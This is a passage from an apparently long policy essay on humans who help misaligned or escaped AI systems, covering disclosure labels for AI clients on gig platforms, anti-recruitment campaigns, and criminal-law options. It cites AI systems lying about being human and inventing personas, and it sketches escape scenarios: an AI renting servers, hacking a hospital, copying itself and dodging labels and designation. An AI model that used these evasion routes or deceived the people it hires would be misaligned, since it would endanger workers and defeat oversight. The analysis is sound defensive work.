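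Disclosure seems to matter less for written arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although over 90% of the participants who saw a label believed it. People apparently judged the argument on its content, whereas a customer deciding whether to take a loan over the phone has to rely more on the caller.

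None of these participants were looking for work. The closest evidence on workers is *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI. Only about 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. However, human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, and the applicants knew that a real company was behind the interview, so they had much less reason to be suspicious than someone who gets an anonymous request to move a parcel.

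I expect a courier to behave more like these applicants than like the loan customers, because he also wants the job. RentAHuman's workers know that they may be working for an AI, and the typical listing there still drew dozens of applications. So a label that says only "AI" will probably put off only a small share of workers, and that share will shrink as AI clients become ordinary.

### An AI that will not label itself

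One objection to disclosure laws is that a misaligned AI with something to hide will not disclose that it is an AI. GPT-4 lied when the freelancer asked if it was a robot, and AISI's agent invented people on GitHub.

Labels on honest agents could even make the dishonest ones more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents post 30% of all jobs on a platform. Without labels, a courier who knows this should assume a 30% chance that any given client is an AI. If 95% of the agents' jobs then carry a label, the chance for a job without one is

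0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%

The courier now has good reason to think that an unlabelled client is human, which helps an agent that hides its identity. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When they put warnings on some false news headlines, participants found the false ones without warnings slightly more believable.

Disclosure labels need not depend on the AI's cooperation, because a developer can build its agent's email tool to add a notice to every message after the model has finished writing. A misaligned agent that uses this tool cannot leave the notice out, though it could open an email account elsewhere. Disclosure rules also make some misbehaviour easier to detect. Developers who monitor their agents' logs may struggle to recognise a hidden goal, but they can easily search for a false answer to "Are you a robot?"

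Legislators could also make platforms responsible for the label, since a platform knows how each job reached it. RentAHuman ignored this information when it marked the client as "human" in 300 of 303 listings. It could have labelled the 99 listings from its programmatic channels "posted by software", which would have been accurate even where a person had written the script. An agent that operates the ordinary website through a browser would still avoid the label, so platforms would also have to look for signs of automation and ask account owners whether they use agents.

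Current law requires little of platforms. The European Commission only encourages them to preserve labels that others have added, and California's bot law expressly imposes no duty on platforms. An early draft of the California bill would have made platforms act on users' reports of suspected bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that platforms would silence real people, and legislators dropped the requirement. The risk is smaller if platforms label reported accounts instead of removing them, but workers might still avoid a human client mislabelled as an AI.

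The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires gig platforms to tell workers about automated systems that assign jobs, set pay or close accounts. The directive also covers self-employed workers, which avoids the difficulty with Connecticut's rule. But it applies to the platform's own software, not to clients' agents. Extending it to those agents would be a fairly small change, at least for agents that the platform can detect.

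If a platform requires labels and discovers an unlabelled agent, it can also suspend the account for breaking that rule, without working out what the parcel was for.

### Who would act on a label?

Unwitting helpers have the most to gain from disclosure, but they can't learn the purpose of a job just from knowing that the client is an AI. Knowing this may prompt them to ask more questions, and the name of the person behind the agent gives them someone to ask. If every harmless errand carries a label, people will soon ignore the labels, a problem the European Commission acknowledges and calls "banner blindness".

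Wilfully blind helpers will mostly ignore the label, since an AI client who pays on time gives them no new reason to stop.

Disclosure may do harm when it reaches sympathetic helpers. Someone who would turn down a stranger's request for money might grant it because an AI is asking. The iLands agents relied on this, apparently with little success. The experiments on loans and cooperation suggest that most people become less generous when they learn they are dealing with a machine. Disclosure would therefore attract only a minority, but that could be enough for an AI that needs one person to rent a server.

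Rules about what an AI may claim might protect these people better than a label. From January 2027, New York will forbid companion chatbots from suggesting to children that the chatbots have emotions or a real relationship with them, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The law does not protect adults, who are more likely to have a bank account or a staff login that a misaligned AI could use.

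Committed helpers already know they are helping an AI. For them, as for the wilfully blind, a label matters mainly as evidence. If the platform records that a worker saw the label and accepted the job anyway, he cannot later claim he thought the client was human. Prosecutors would still have to prove what he knew about the purpose. An inaccurate label could help the worker instead, because someone who took one of the 99 RentAHuman jobs that software posted could point out that the platform's own records called the client human.

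## Does public education stop people from being used?

Public education tries to prepare people through advertising, school lessons and staff training before any client approaches them, whereas a disclosure label gives a worker information about one client. The closest models for a campaign about AI recruiters are campaigns that warn people about money launderers and Russian intelligence.

### Recognise, refuse, report

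These campaigns ask people to do up to three things: recognise a dangerous offer, refuse it and report it.

Campaigns against money muling put much effort into helping people recognise it, because many don't know the crime exists. The UK government's *Lived experiences of money muling* found that 53% of survey respondents had never heard the term or didn't know what it meant. Former mules had not realised that the money was criminal. They had judged the risk by whether they felt safe and trusted the person asking, and gave little thought to the law. A British survey of students, described in Student Times' *Britain’s True Crime Craze Hides a Dangerous Blind Spot for Students*, found that 65% did not know muling could lead to expulsion or the loss of their student loan. The banking association UK Finance and Cifas responded with a short video in the style of a true crime drama. Cifas also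 tells students never to engage with job adverts that seem too good to be true.

The #DontBeaMule campaign, which Europol (2022) offered in 26 languages, covers all three steps. It explains how recruiters operate and tells anyone who suspects they are a mule to stop transferring money and contact their bank and the police.

In September 2025 Germany's federal police office (BKA) and three intelligence services launched a campaign called "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"). They ask social media users to turn down approaches and report them (BKA, 2025). *Sabotage stoppen*, a multilingual flyer from the domestic intelligence service (BfV), lists paid tasks to watch for, such as spreading pro-Russian slogans or observing particular people, and gives a phone number and an email address.

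Ukraine has done the most to get people to report recruiters. In December 2024 its security service, the SBU, opened a chatbot called "Burn the FSB agent". It put the chatbot on Telegram because recruiters used Telegram most, according to Perepechko's *The “Blow the FSB Officer Cover” bot has been launched in Ukraine*. Users describe the proposed crime and pass on the recruiter's contact details. The wider campaign uses billboards, trains and text messages, according to TSN's *Стало відомо, скільки агентів РФ затримала СБУ від весни 2024 року* (2025). Officers also visit schools.

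### Reach is easy to count

Organisers of these campaigns mostly report how many people they reached. The British schools programme on muling had signed up over 300 schools and sent them more than 16,000 leaflets, letters and other resources, according to UK Finance. In May 2026 the German government told parliament that its campaign had achieved its goal because it had received public attention, a standard that any well-publicised campaign would meet (Bundestag, *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)*, 2026).

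Britain set a harder target for its general anti-fraud campaign, whose first advertisements ran in February and March 2024. It wanted fraud to fall by 10%. The UK Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud* (2024) announced an evaluation of attitudes and behaviour. According to BioCatch's *A good start with a missed landing*, the evaluation found that the campaign reached nearly everyone, was remembered by many people and measurably changed behaviour, but BioCatch thinks it probably missed the 10% target. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in saying that advertising isn't enough, although it praises the campaign's design.

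There is very weak evidence that public education has had an effect on British money mules. Young people's share of suspected cases fell from 64% in early 2023 to 61% in 2024 and 57% in early 2026, though the later figures leave out 30-year-olds. A successful campaign aimed at young people could explain the fall, but so could recruiters starting to approach older people.

Ukraine has published the most figures. Its "Bust FSB agent" chatbot had received over 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts by April 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*, 2025) and 18,000 by February 2026 (LB.ua, 2026), which is more than 1,000 a month throughout. These reports show that people will use a convenient reporting channel, but many of them would presumably have refused the recruitment offer anyway.

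Olena Semikina, an adviser to the SBU's leadership, told LB.ua's panel in February that the school talks had proved effective and that the SBU was preventing 80% of sabotage and terrorist attacks. The agency's later figures are hard to reconcile with the 80% figure. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU launches new campaign against Russian recruitment of Ukrainians* (2026), the SBU counts over 300 attempts in 2026, of which it and the police uncovered 249 and prevented 84, or at most 28%. The 80% looks more like the share they uncovered, though the SBU may have counted differently in February.

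Ukrainian police saw fewer cases of child recruitment after a peak in late summer and early autumn 2024, while reports of approaches to children rose sharply, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2025). But the decline began before the chatbot opened and doesn't seem to have lasted. The SBU detained more than 700 recruits between spring 2024 and mid-2025, about 175 of them minors, according to Babel's *З весни 2024 року в Україні затримали понад 700 людей* (2025). RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that 365 minors were recruited from 2024 to 2026, or 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380. If these counts are comparable, there were about as many known recruits in the second half of the period as in the first. Recruitment could still have fallen if the chatbot helped the SBU catch a larger share of recruits, but these figures don't show whether it did.

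### Two large trials of phishing training

Employers have tested training against deception far more rigorously than governments have tested their campaigns. The training usually covers phishing, in which an email tricks someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The employer randomly divided them into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. Anyone who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the control group.

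Across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. Under 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to the click rate on the vacation email. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

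The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. Over half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it long before.

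Training did worse in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021), which followed some 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed half of them a training page whenever they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later and smaller study, found that training reduced clicks slightly. But as Ho and colleagues point out, employees who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well, so most of the benefit may come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

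What people learn also fades. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their old level four to five months after training, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past victims of telephone fraud about a scam, then had a former telemarketer call them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. The warnings made people less likely to accept, but a warning about that exact scam had lost some of its effect by the fourth week.

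These results could be too pessimistic about recruitment, because an employee clicks on a phishing email within seconds, in the middle of other work, while someone considering a strange job can take a day to think about it or ask a friend. On the other hand, an AI recruiter can answer questions, unlike a phishing email. In either case, a school talk is unlikely to help much with an offer that arrives six months later.

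### Warnings at the moment of decision

People don't have to remember a warning that appears just as they are about to act. Many banks show fraud warnings when a customer sends money, but few have published trials of them. The best-measured warnings of this kind are in web browsers. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong tested 60 people with simulated phishing emails. Of those whose browser blocked the fake site with a full-page warning, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a warning that did not interrupt them.

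*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, covers more than 25 million browser warnings that real users saw. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings, which are often false alarms.

Warnings about payments or jobs probably work less well than these. A user loses nothing by leaving a website, whereas a courier who heeds a warning gives up $40. Fraudsters also prepare their victims for warnings, for example by telling them that the bank shows everyone the same message. An AI agent could keep reassuring a worker while the warning was on the screen.

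Even so, a gig platform is well placed to deliver such a warning, because workers have to press a button to accept a job. The warning should interrupt them, describe what is odd about the job, and include a way to report it. It should also appear rarely, because workers who saw it on every tenth errand would learn to click past it, as Chrome's users did.

### Why one report is worth more than many refusals

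A person who refuses a job protects himself, but the client can ask somebody else. The median listing on RentAHuman had 29 applications. Suppose a campaign were so successful that each of 29 applicants would refuse a harmful job with 90% probability. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is still

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

Now suppose that each applicant has only a 5% chance of reporting the job. The chance of at least one report is

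1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 77%

Where helpers are plentiful, a campaign that gets a few people to report could achieve more than one that gets nearly everyone to refuse. Both results are too optimistic because they assume applicants judge independently, when all of them read the same listing and will tend to miss the same things. Reporting also works only if the platform acts before somebody finishes the job.

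When an AI needs one particular person's help, that person's refusal can be enough to stop it. The GitHub maintainer in AISI's test stopped the malicious code just by refusing it. Training for people in similar positions, such as other maintainers or employees of AI developers, can therefore focus on recognizing and refusing such requests, and there are few enough of these people to repeat the training often.

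Young people in Ukraine were slow to report approaches at first. According to Babel, about 50 minors had told the juvenile police about approaches by the end of May 2025, when more than three times as many were in detention for such work. Others may have reported through the chatbot. Officers who spoke at schools gave pupils their personal phone numbers, which seems a sensible way to ease the fear of getting into trouble.

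### Signs that an AI can fake

Advice about fake jobs has often treated a lack of human contact as a warning sign. In Presseportal (2021), German police told jobseekers to be careful if there was no personal contact. Regensburger Nachrichten's *eBay Kleinanzeigen im Fokus* similarly warns that reputable employers don't usually communicate only by email or messenger.

AI systems have made the advice to insist on a call less reliable, as the job interviews at Andon Labs' shop showed. Video calls can be faked too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with what looked like his colleagues. Human fraudsters made that call, but an AI agent could use the same technology. A campaign that taught people to insist on a call would lead them to put more trust in a client who passed this test, even if the client was an AI.

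The table gives a rough judgement of some candidate signs.

| Sign | Could an AI avoid it? | Do honest clients show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will not speak live | Yes, by imitating a voice or face | Often, for small errands |
| Pays far more than usual | Yes, by paying the normal rate | Sometimes, when in a hurry |
| Wants the job kept secret | Partly, by inventing a reason | Sometimes, for a surprise party or a business plan |
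| Wants an unknown parcel collected | Not if it needs the parcel | Constantly |
| Wants to use the worker's account or identity | Not if it needs one | Rarely |

The German government thinks users cannot tell at first glance that an intelligence service is behind an account, but that the tasks and very secretive behaviour may give it away. The SBU also lists tasks as warning signs, including dropping off an unknown package, photographing a site and buying certain materials at a hardware shop. These warnings are useful in a country at war, but such tasks are ordinary work on a gig platform.

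A request for an account or an identity is a better warning sign, because few honest clients need one and a misaligned AI often would. Regensburger Nachrichten advises never opening accounts for other people, and a worker can follow that rule without working out who is asking.

Such rules matter because recruiters change their story. According to 62.ua (2026), Russian recruiters posed as SBU officers on a large scale in 2026, sending people forged summonses and offering to drop the invented charges in return for "tasks". Semikina described a retired soldier who was certain he was working for Ukraine, so a warning about Russian agents was no use to him. The SBU now tells people that it never sets dubious tasks or sends official documents by messenger. An AI agent could pose as a platform's fraud department, or as a developer's staff hunting for an escaped system, so platforms and developers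 should publish similar rules before anyone tries it.

### Side effects

General suspicion would block far more honest requests than harmful ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million tasks are harmful. If a campaign made workers turn down 1% of the harmless ones, about 100,000 honest requests would go unanswered, at least for a while, and the workers would lose the pay. Some clients would suffer more than others. If workers demanded a live phone call, a client who is deaf or speaks little of the local language could fail a check that an AI would pass easily.

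Frequent warnings also tire people. Ho and colleagues cite research in which employees reported stress and fatigue from security reminders. Workers who are often warned about AI clients may become anxious about all of them.

Publicity can also inform people who want to help. An SBU spokesman quoted by Babel said most of the Ukrainian recruits knew what they were doing. The promised payments ranged from $100 to $1,000, and somebody short of money might take a warning about paid tasks on Telegram as a tip about where to find work. Ukrainian officials try to counter this by stressing the danger. Semikina said the handlers call people who carry bombs for them "meat". In March 2025, Russian handlers remotely detonated a bomb that two teenagers were carrying in Ivano-Frankivsk, killing one of them.

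A campaign about misaligned AI would face a similar problem with people who sympathize with the AI. They could learn from a poster about an escaped system looking for a server that such systems exist and what they need. The advice "Never rent a server for someone you only know online" reveals much less, and people who don't realize they are dealing with an AI could follow it too.

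## Can criminal law deter people who knowingly help?

Some people will knowingly help a misaligned AI despite warnings. The threat of prison might deter some of them, but only if helping is a crime, which is often unclear.

Most crimes require a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A person who commits the act for someone else without that state of mind is an innocent agent. Krook retells a sixteenth-century case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and treated his wife as his instrument. A courier who unknowingly delivers something dangerous is also an innocent agent.

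Someone who knowingly helps with another person's crime is an accomplice. In *R v Jogee*, the leading English judgment, Hughes and Toulson (2016) explain that an accomplice must assist or encourage the crime, intend to do so, and know the facts that make it a crime. They cite a 1950 case about a builder who illegally charged £250 above the maximum price for a house. Magistrates convicted two of his solicitors of helping him, but a higher court quashed the convictions because the solicitors hadn't known about the £250.

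A person can be convicted as an accomplice without knowing every detail of the crime. In one case, a member of a Northern Irish paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in the car were going to attack the inn, and he was convicted even though he did not know whether they would use guns or a bomb.

### The missing criminal

Suppose a woman rents a server in her own name and gives the password to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. She knows it plans to break into a hospital's computers, and it does. If she had given the password to a human hacker who did the same thing, she would be an accomplice to the hacking.

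An accomplice is guilty of the same offence as the person who commits it, whom lawyers call the principal. An AI system cannot be convicted as a principal because it is not a legal person and, in law, can neither act nor have a guilty mind, as Krook explains. Someone who knowingly helps an AI system cause harm may therefore not have helped commit a crime.

In English law, an accomplice can be guilty even if the person who did the act is not. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker out on a tractor with a badly maintained trailer hitch, and the trailer came loose and killed someone. The jury acquitted the driver but convicted the employer of procuring the offence. The driver was a person, though, and a court might refuse to extend the rule to software.

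Prosecutors could instead argue that the woman committed the hacking herself, using the AI as her tool. Someone who releases a computer virus can be convicted even though the virus does the damage. US federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they had performed it themselves. This argument would work well against someone who started the AI and directed it to attack the hospital. It would be weaker against the woman, who only supplied a server after the AI had chosen its target.

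If the hacker were human, his free choice would normally break the chain of causation between the woman's act and the damage. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man had not caused the other man's death, because the other man chose to inject it. A prosecutor could reply that an AI system's choice doesn't break the chain, since the law doesn't recognise it as a person's choice. The AI's lack of legal personhood would then count against the woman instead of protecting her. The argument is clever, but to accept it, a jury would have to convict her of hacking that she neither planned nor carried out.

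### Assisting a crime that nobody commits

English law offers a better route through the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which created three offences of encouraging or assisting crime. The first covers someone who does something capable of assisting an offence and intends to assist it. The second covers someone who does such an act believing that the offence will happen and that the act will assist it. The third covers someone who believes that one of several crimes will happen but doesn't know which, so it suits a helper who knows only that the AI is planning something illegal.

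Someone who helps with a crime can now be guilty even if the crime never happens. Under the old law, someone who helped without encouraging was not guilty of incitement if the other person never committed the crime, a gap the Court of Appeal describes in *Sadique* (2013), published by The National Archives. Police could now arrest the woman before the AI had attacked anyone, and her maximum sentence would usually be the same as for the crime she assisted. Krook misses this change in the law when he writes that hired workers who did not encourage the crime are immune if it doesn't go ahead.

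The defendant in *Sadique* supplied chemicals that drug dealers used to dilute cocaine. The chemicals themselves were legal, like a rented server, so the offences can apply to people who sell ordinary things to criminals.

The Act also covers perpetrators who lack a guilty mind. Prosecutors can instead show that the helper would have had the required intent if she had done the act herself. This seems well suited to prosecuting someone who helps an AI, but Parliament had human perpetrators in mind. The official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* describe the act as done by "another person", and an MP who explained the clauses to a Commons committee also assumed this (TheyWorkForYou, 2007). The offences themselves never use that phrase, but they require an act that "would amount to the commission of" an offence, and it is debatable whether anything an AI system does could meet that description.

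Judges may find this question difficult to resolve. The UK Parliament's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) reports that the Commons Justice Committee called the offences "tortuous", a word it took from the Court of Appeal. Parliament could settle the question by adding one sentence. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill about developers of advanced models, has suitable wording, covering conduct by an AI that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a criminal offense".

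The Act allows a defence for people who prove that they acted reasonably. A researcher who rented the server to trap and study the AI might well succeed with this defence. Someone who knew about the hospital and wanted to save the AI from deletion would find that much harder.

### If she knew only that it had escaped

Now suppose the woman knew the AI had escaped but had no idea it would hack anyone. Running software on a rented computer is not a crime, so she may not have assisted one. Prosecutors would have to look for an offence in her own actions.

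Fraud is the most promising charge. If a helper rented a server for an AI system but told the cloud provider that nobody else would use it, she lied to get it. The US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a lie that induces a deal can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend the other side to lose money. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie mattered to the provider and that computing time counts as property. Such cases would be easier if providers asked every new customer who else would use the server.

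An escaped AI may also have taken its own weights (the numbers that define the model), which its developer may keep secret. US law punishes people who knowingly receive trade secrets that somebody obtained without authorisation. But the law applies only if they intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person who shelters an AI out of pity might not intend that.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is of limited use here. Its penalties range from one year to twenty years in prison, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes, but the woman had permission to use the server she rented. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also made it harder to treat the misuse of permitted access as hacking, so breaking the provider's terms of service alone probably doesn't violate the Act.

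### Suspecting and not asking

People who suspect the truth may avoid learning it so they can later deny knowing it. American courts treat some of them as if they had known, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

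The test is stricter than most people expect. Someone who rents out servers, notices that a client is paying three times the going rate, and asks nothing has probably not met it. She might think the client is in a hurry or foolish, and keeping quiet isn't clearly a deliberate action. Prosecutors would have a much better case if she wrote to the client, "don't tell me what this is for".

Wilful blindness can also substitute only for knowledge. An article on generative AI in Mondaq explains that knowledge is not enough to make someone an accomplice under American law, because an accomplice must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Someone who rents out her name for $200 may not care whether the client's crime succeeds. Two of the English offences avoid this problem because belief that a crime will happen is enough, but someone who merely suspects a crime does not have that belief.

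The table sets out the options for the server renter.

| What she knew | Most promising charge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would attack the hospital | Assisting an offence, in England; causing one, in the US | Whether an AI's act can amount to an offence |
| It would commit some crime | The third English offence | The same, and the charge must list the possible crimes |
| It had escaped | Fraud on the cloud provider | She may not have lied |
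| Something was wrong | Any of these, through wilful blindness in the US | Proving what she believed and how she avoided finding out |
| Nothing | None | She is innocent |

### Twenty outcomes and strict liability

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is the most detailed study of who would be liable when an AI agent hires people to commit a crime. It considers the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker in five scenarios: a misaligned agent, a user with criminal intentions, an unknown user, a group of users and a team of agents. Of the twenty outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in one, for the user who orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on a person's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine he finds no liability.

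The nine "no" verdicts are less alarming than they sound, because five concern the AI system itself, which no court can convict in any scenario. Another concerns the unknown user, whom the police cannot find but could charge if they did. Only eight of Krook's individual verdicts are an outright "no", so he seems to have counted a developer whose liability is "very unlikely" as the ninth.

In all five scenarios, whether criminal law can deter hired workers depends on what they know. The important gap is therefore when a misaligned AI hires only people who know too little for the law to deter them. Splitting a task among several workers makes this more likely.

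Krook also discusses a user who orders one crime and gets a larger one. He says that liability depends on whether the user foresaw the larger crime as possible, and cites *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1985 case. That test is no longer the law in England. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), the defendant, Jogee, stood outside a house with a bottle and urged on a friend, who stabbed a man to death inside. The judge had told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he realised that his friend might use a knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court unanimously held that *Chan Wing-Siu* was wrong and that foresight is only evidence of an intention to assist, although it can be strong evidence.

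This makes it harder to convict people who help an AI system while knowing roughly what it might do. Almost anyone who shelters an escaped AI could foresee that it might hack something, and under the old rule that could have been enough to convict them of the hacking if they had joined the AI in some lesser crime. A jury would now have to find that they meant to help with the hacking, though not that they wanted it to happen. A helper who hopes the AI will behave, but lends it a server on the understanding that it will hack if it has to, is still guilty.

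Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, which makes people guilty whether or not they knew or were careless. It would apply to users and hired workers where the risks are "common knowledge". He makes this proposal in the introduction and conclusion, but when he discusses workers, he says only that they must know the nature of the crime and may in time acquire a duty to take reasonable care.

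Strict liability would mainly hurt unwitting helpers. In the earlier example, one gig task in 100,000 served a harmful AI. At that rate, a courier who did 1,000 jobs a year would have about a 1% chance each year of unknowingly committing a crime. He could lower that risk only by turning down work. Strict liability would also give the police a way to hold the worker responsible when the user can't be identified. Krook himself notes that they may have a strong incentive to find one in such cases.

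Limiting strict liability to risks that are common knowledge doesn't help much. If everybody knows that a certain job is probably criminal, a jury will usually infer that the worker knew it too. If not everybody knows, strict liability punishes the people who didn't. Parliament rejected a similar result in the Serious Crime Act 2007. The Act's official notes give the example of a drunk man who asks a friend to drive him home, when neither knows that the friend has just been disqualified from driving. The friend is guilty because driving while disqualified is a strict liability offence, but the notes say it would not be fair to punish the passenger.

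A duty of care is more defensible, especially for a short list of acts that honest clients rarely request, such as lending out a verified account. A worker could comply by following one simple rule, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what he thought the account was for.

### Treating an AI system like a terrorist group

Terrorism law avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require prosecutors to connect a helper to any particular crime. US law makes it an offence to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the government has designated as a terrorist organisation. Support includes money, equipment, lodging and services. The helper must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but doesn't have to intend any violence. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if a death results.

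In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated organisation, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could make this a crime, because even peaceful help could free up the PKK's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. People could still speak in favour of the PKK if they did so independently.

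If a similar law covered the escaped AI, the server renter would be guilty as soon as she knowingly gave it a server, even if she only wanted to save it from deletion. The court's point about freeing up resources arguably applies better to computing power than to legal training, since a server that keeps an AI running can serve every purpose the AI has. The law might also cover someone who drafted a legal petition at the AI's request, but it would not cover someone who campaigned for AI rights independently.

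The existing law wouldn't allow the government to designate an AI system, because it covers only foreign organisations that engage in terrorism or terrorist activity. Under sanctions law, the US Treasury can freeze the property of people and groups on its sanctions list and forbid Americans to deal with them, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and runs largely on software that nobody can change or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that this software was not property that a foreign person could own, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025. An escaped AI system would raise the same problem, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

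Such a law would have to define what is on the list. A terrorist group has a name and members, but an AI system can copy itself, and the copies can change. The government could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files, but changing a single number in them produces a different fingerprint, and cloud providers don't routinely inspect what their customers run. Listing every copy of a named model that runs without its developer's permission would be better. This would work for a model whose weights are secret, since any copy outside the company is unauthorised, but not for a model that anyone can download, because thousands of people may be running it legally. In that case, the government would have to list the accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that the rogue copy used, and the AI could replace them.

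Someone would also need to be able to challenge a mistaken designation. An AI system cannot go to court as a designated group can, and its developer might prefer not to draw attention to it.

Material support law has had side effects that a law on AI would probably share. Aid organisations said that fear of prosecution hampered famine relief in parts of Somalia controlled by the militant group al-Shabaab. A ban on helping a designated AI could deter researchers who wanted to study it, or anyone trying to persuade it to shut down, unless the law exempted them. Designating an AI would also show sympathisers that it needed help.

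Even so, designation seems worth keeping available for a specific system that the authorities know has escaped and is dangerous. A cloud provider or bank that ignored the list of designated systems would risk penalties, so the list would affect firms as well as devoted helpers. Designation would not help against an AI that nobody has identified yet.

### Bills in Congress

None of the recent American bills on rogue AI described here makes it a crime simply to help an escaped AI system. They mostly put duties on developers, as the AI Kill Switch Act from Rep. Lieu's office does, but two might apply to the server renter.

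The AI Agent Accountability Act comes closest to covering people who knowingly help. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. By calling the agent reckless, the bill treats the AI as if it had a state of mind, which gets around the lack of a criminal for the operator to have helped. Much would depend on who counts as an operator. The woman pays for the server, but she has handed over the password and gives the AI no instructions, so her lawyer would argue that the AI is its own operator.

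The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would ban developing or deploying certain very capable systems. People who violated the ban or tried to circumvent it could get up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The banned systems include those that can subvert shutdown commands, which may well describe an AI that has escaped. Giving such an AI a server might then count as deploying it. The bill would be hard to pass, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

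Victims may have a better chance in civil court. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams. If the woman counts as a user, the hospital could sue her, though she could still argue that she didn't cause the damage or couldn't have foreseen it.

A narrow new offence could avoid most of the problems above. It might apply to anyone who gives an AI system money, computing power, an account or an identity, knowing that it is running without the permission of anyone entitled to run it, and believing that it will do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This would cover the committed helper and some sympathetic helpers, but not the courier or a person who thinks the AI is harmless. Legislators could drop the requirement of belief, as terrorism law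 does, but should then probably limit the offence to designated systems, so that people know which ones they may not help.

### Would the threat of prison work?

Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. One reason is that offenders tend to care less about years that are far in the future. Suppose that someone gives each year in prison only 80% of the weight of the year before. A sentence of T years then weighs as much as

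(1 − 0.8^T) / (1 − 0.8)

first years. That comes to about 4.5 for a ten-year sentence and 4.9 for a twenty-year one. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only 11% worse, while doubling the chance of being caught makes it twice as bad.

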